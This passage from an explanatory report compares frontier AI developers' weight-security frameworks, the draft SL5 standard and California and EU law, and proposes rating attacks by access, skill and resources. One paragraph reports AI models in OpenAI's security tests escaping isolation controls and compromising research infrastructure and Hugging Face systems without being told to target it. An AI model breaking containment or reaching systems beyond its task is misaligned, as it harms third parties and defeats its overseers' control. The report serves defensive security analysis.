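The frameworks give the most attention to staff access. Besides its ASL-3 controls, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ includes a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks, but measures to stop one person from acting alone begin only at Security Level 3, so a researcher with broad access could still be a single point of failure at Level 2+.

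All three companies' policies also address the training pipeline. Google DeepMind lists checking training data for tampering and says untrusted inputs should be processed in isolated environments. OpenAI requires continuous vetting of suppliers and software libraries. Anthropic suggests centrally controlling outside applications and software updates to guard against opportunistic theft.

The policies give less detail about file size and shared hardware. OpenAI restricts outgoing data by default where it runs models in isolated environments, and Google DeepMind adds measures against data exfiltration at SL3 and better data-centre security at SL4. Neither company specifies a transfer rate or explains how it would protect weights from a dishonest cloud operator.

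These policies treat customers mainly as people who might misuse a model, for instance to build a weapon. Their security levels therefore barely address distillation, in which a customer collects a model's answers to train a rival model. OpenAI promises rate limits on "interface access to model parameters", but these apply to authorised staff who work with the weights and would not stop a customer from distilling the model.

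### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 draft, dated March 2026 and released more widely in May, is designed around the attacker that the company policies leave out. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay keeps each control's original text and adds requirements for a particular setting. For example, the catalogue requires two people to approve chosen actions. The draft applies this to operations on the most sensitive weights and requires one of the two to belong to the most heavily vetted group of staff.

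This format suits organisations that already use the federal controls, and it makes the additions easy to see. But version 0.1 covers only measures that take a long time to prepare. A full SL5 system would also need most of the controls in existing high-security government standards, so a developer could meet every requirement in the draft and still fall short of SL5.

The draft calls for two layers of isolation. The SL5 network, which may span several sites, has no connection to outside networks, and the weight enclaves inside it are isolated from the rest of the network. Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

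The draft treats inputs and outputs as assets to protect alongside the weights. It includes outputs because an attacker could use them to distil the model. It also calls for screening inputs and keeping the network closed to the public, which removes ordinary query access. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5.

Three kinds of preparation have to start years ahead:

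- **Buildings.** Areas with access to protected information need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and entrances that admit one person at a time. Wireless devices are forbidden.
- **Chips.** A developer has to ask for security features while the manufacturer is still designing the accelerator. The draft wants chips that can protect the weights even if the attacker controls the host computer, and says current products fall short.
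- **People.** Five levels of vetting range from basic checks to interviews with the employee and with references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest.

The vetting may not be strong enough. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't investigate people as governments can, and that developers may need government help. But Thiergart had argued in 2025 that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens.

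The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, says that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that SL5 will probably arrive too late for the first models able to automate AI research. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority state operation, and estimated that building such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

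### What the law requires

California and the European Union both require developers to address weight security, but neither specifies a RAND security level. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

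SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Weight theft counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovered a theft by a foreign state that had caused no such harm might have no duty under this provision to report it.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

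The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The protections should last until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download.

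OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of rules. The published document summarizes the fuller framework required under the EU code, so regulators may know which attackers OpenAI plans for even though the public does not. Both sets of rules let developers choose their own security goal, though the EU code sets a minimum, so two companies could comply while preparing for very different attackers.

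### Whether one scale is still enough

RAND's 2024 scores are the best argument for keeping a single scale. All 38 attack vectors, including those specific to AI, were feasible for OC5, so a developer able to stop the strongest states would have dealt with all five surfaces. The scale also gives companies an order for improving their defences.

That argument is strongest at SL5, which no developer has promised to reach. Below SL5, a developer needs to know its decisive tier, and it can't determine that from what the strongest attackers can do.

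Critics of a single scale can point out that access, money and legal cover don't rise together. A chief executive may have more access than any spy but no hacking skill. A rival developer may have billions of dollars and never enter the network. A government can order a data-centre operator in its own country to cooperate, which a richer foreign attacker cannot do. Anthropic already treats legal position separately. It recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. It also says companies bound by one need not treat each other as threats to their weights, so a company could stop counting as a threat while keeping all its abilities.

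Companies make different exceptions to the scale, which weakens the argument that a few exceptions are easier to manage than a new system. RAND made one exception when it put insiders in OC3, and Google DeepMind made another with Security Level 2+. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have commitments between SL2 and SL3, but Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded insiders with access to weight systems, while Google DeepMind's extra measures are partly aimed at insiders. Someone who knew only that both were between SL2 and SL3 would miss the difference that matters most when the attacker is a resentful researcher.

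### AI tools in the hands of weaker attackers

A scale can also go out of date if AI gives amateurs abilities that once required a professional team. Nevo argued in 2025 that attackers could use new AI tools immediately against existing flaws, while defenders would often need evaluations, approvals and coordination before changing important systems. Attackers could therefore have the advantage for a while, even if AI eventually helped both sides equally.

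The tools improved quickly. In 2024, RAND's experts thought it was infeasible for OC1, the amateur tier, to find and exploit previously unknown flaws. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold partly as a model's ability to do this in many well-defended systems without human help. If amateurs could freely use such a model, RAND's score would be obsolete.

During OpenAI's internal security tests, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore good evidence of what such models can do, but weaker evidence of what amateurs could do with them, because amateurs would normally face the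 full safeguards.

Finding more software flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them. OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance among security problems that have persisted for decades, which supports Nevo's concern that defence may lag.

Attackers exploit only a small share of publicly known flaws, so a rise in the number of known flaws would not by itself show that attackers had become more capable. But if that share stayed constant, attackers would exploit more flaws as the total grew. For example, if they exploited a hypothetical 1% of known flaws and AI tools doubled the number found in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, they would exploit 1,000 instead of 500. The increase alone would not be enough to tell who the attackers were, or whether amateurs had gained professional abilities.

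AI also helps defenders. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a possibly brief period in which defenders have an advantage. A frontier developer is unusually well placed to use this period because it can search its own software for vulnerabilities with its best model before outsiders have access. The developer's advantage shrinks when a comparable model becomes widely available without safeguards, or when the developer is slow to install fixes.

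Better AI tools would help with some attacks more than others. They can supply programming skill and write convincing phishing messages, but they can't give an outsider permission to open a weight file or a reason to be inside a data centre. An OC1 attacker with a very capable model might match an OC3 group at finding software flaws and still have far less access than an OC3 insider. Moving every attack down by one tier would therefore overstate the danger from some attacks and perhaps understate it from others.

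### Rating each attack separately

An alternative is to rate each attack by the access, skill and resources it requires. An attacker can use it only by meeting all three requirements:

attacker's access ≥ access needed, and
attacker's skill ≥ skill needed, and
attacker's resources ≥ resources needed.

The Common Criteria also rate attacks by several factors, but add the points together. This makes sense when one factor can substitute for another, such as when extra time makes up for limited expertise. It works badly for access, because an attacker can't use programming skill to plug a device into a server in a locked room. An attacker may be able to bribe someone for access, but bribery is better rated as a separate attack with its own requirements.

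The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence about each surface.

| Attack | Access | Skill | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a readable weight file | Permission to open it | Low | Low |
| Broad distillation of a frontier model | Customer accounts | Near-frontier AI engineering | Very high |
| Known flaw in an unpatched shared service | A customer account | Low once a working attack is public | Low |
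| Physical attack on confidential computing | A visit to the server and control of its software | High | Low for equipment |
| Poisoning a particular developer's model through web data | The ability to publish online | High | Uncertain |

These attacks have no single order from easy to hard, because difficulty depends on the attacker. A researcher with file access can carry out the first but probably not the second, and a rival AI company may be able to do the reverse. Better AI tools could lower the skill needed for poisoning, but the physical attack would still require somebody to visit the server.

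Giving each of RAND's 38 vectors three separate ratings would produce 114 ratings, fewer than the 190 scores in its 2024 table. But experts would have to agree on what counts as more access, since a login and a key to the server room give different kinds of access. They would also have to describe likely attackers in the same terms and update the skill ratings as AI improves.

The greatest loss from replacing a single security level with dozens of separate ratings would be a common language. A board can approve "SL4" as a target, a regulator can ask whether a company has reached it, and rivals can promise to match each other. Those promises matter because Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say their strongest recommendations depend on the whole industry adopting them. With separate ratings, a company could advertise its best ones, and outsiders would struggle to compare it with its competitors.

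A developer could publish a single security level as its target and list the exceptions beside it. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this by naming the attackers it excluded. Readers could see from the list that the policy did not promise to defend against a researcher with access to the systems that handle the weights, which a security level alone would not have shown.
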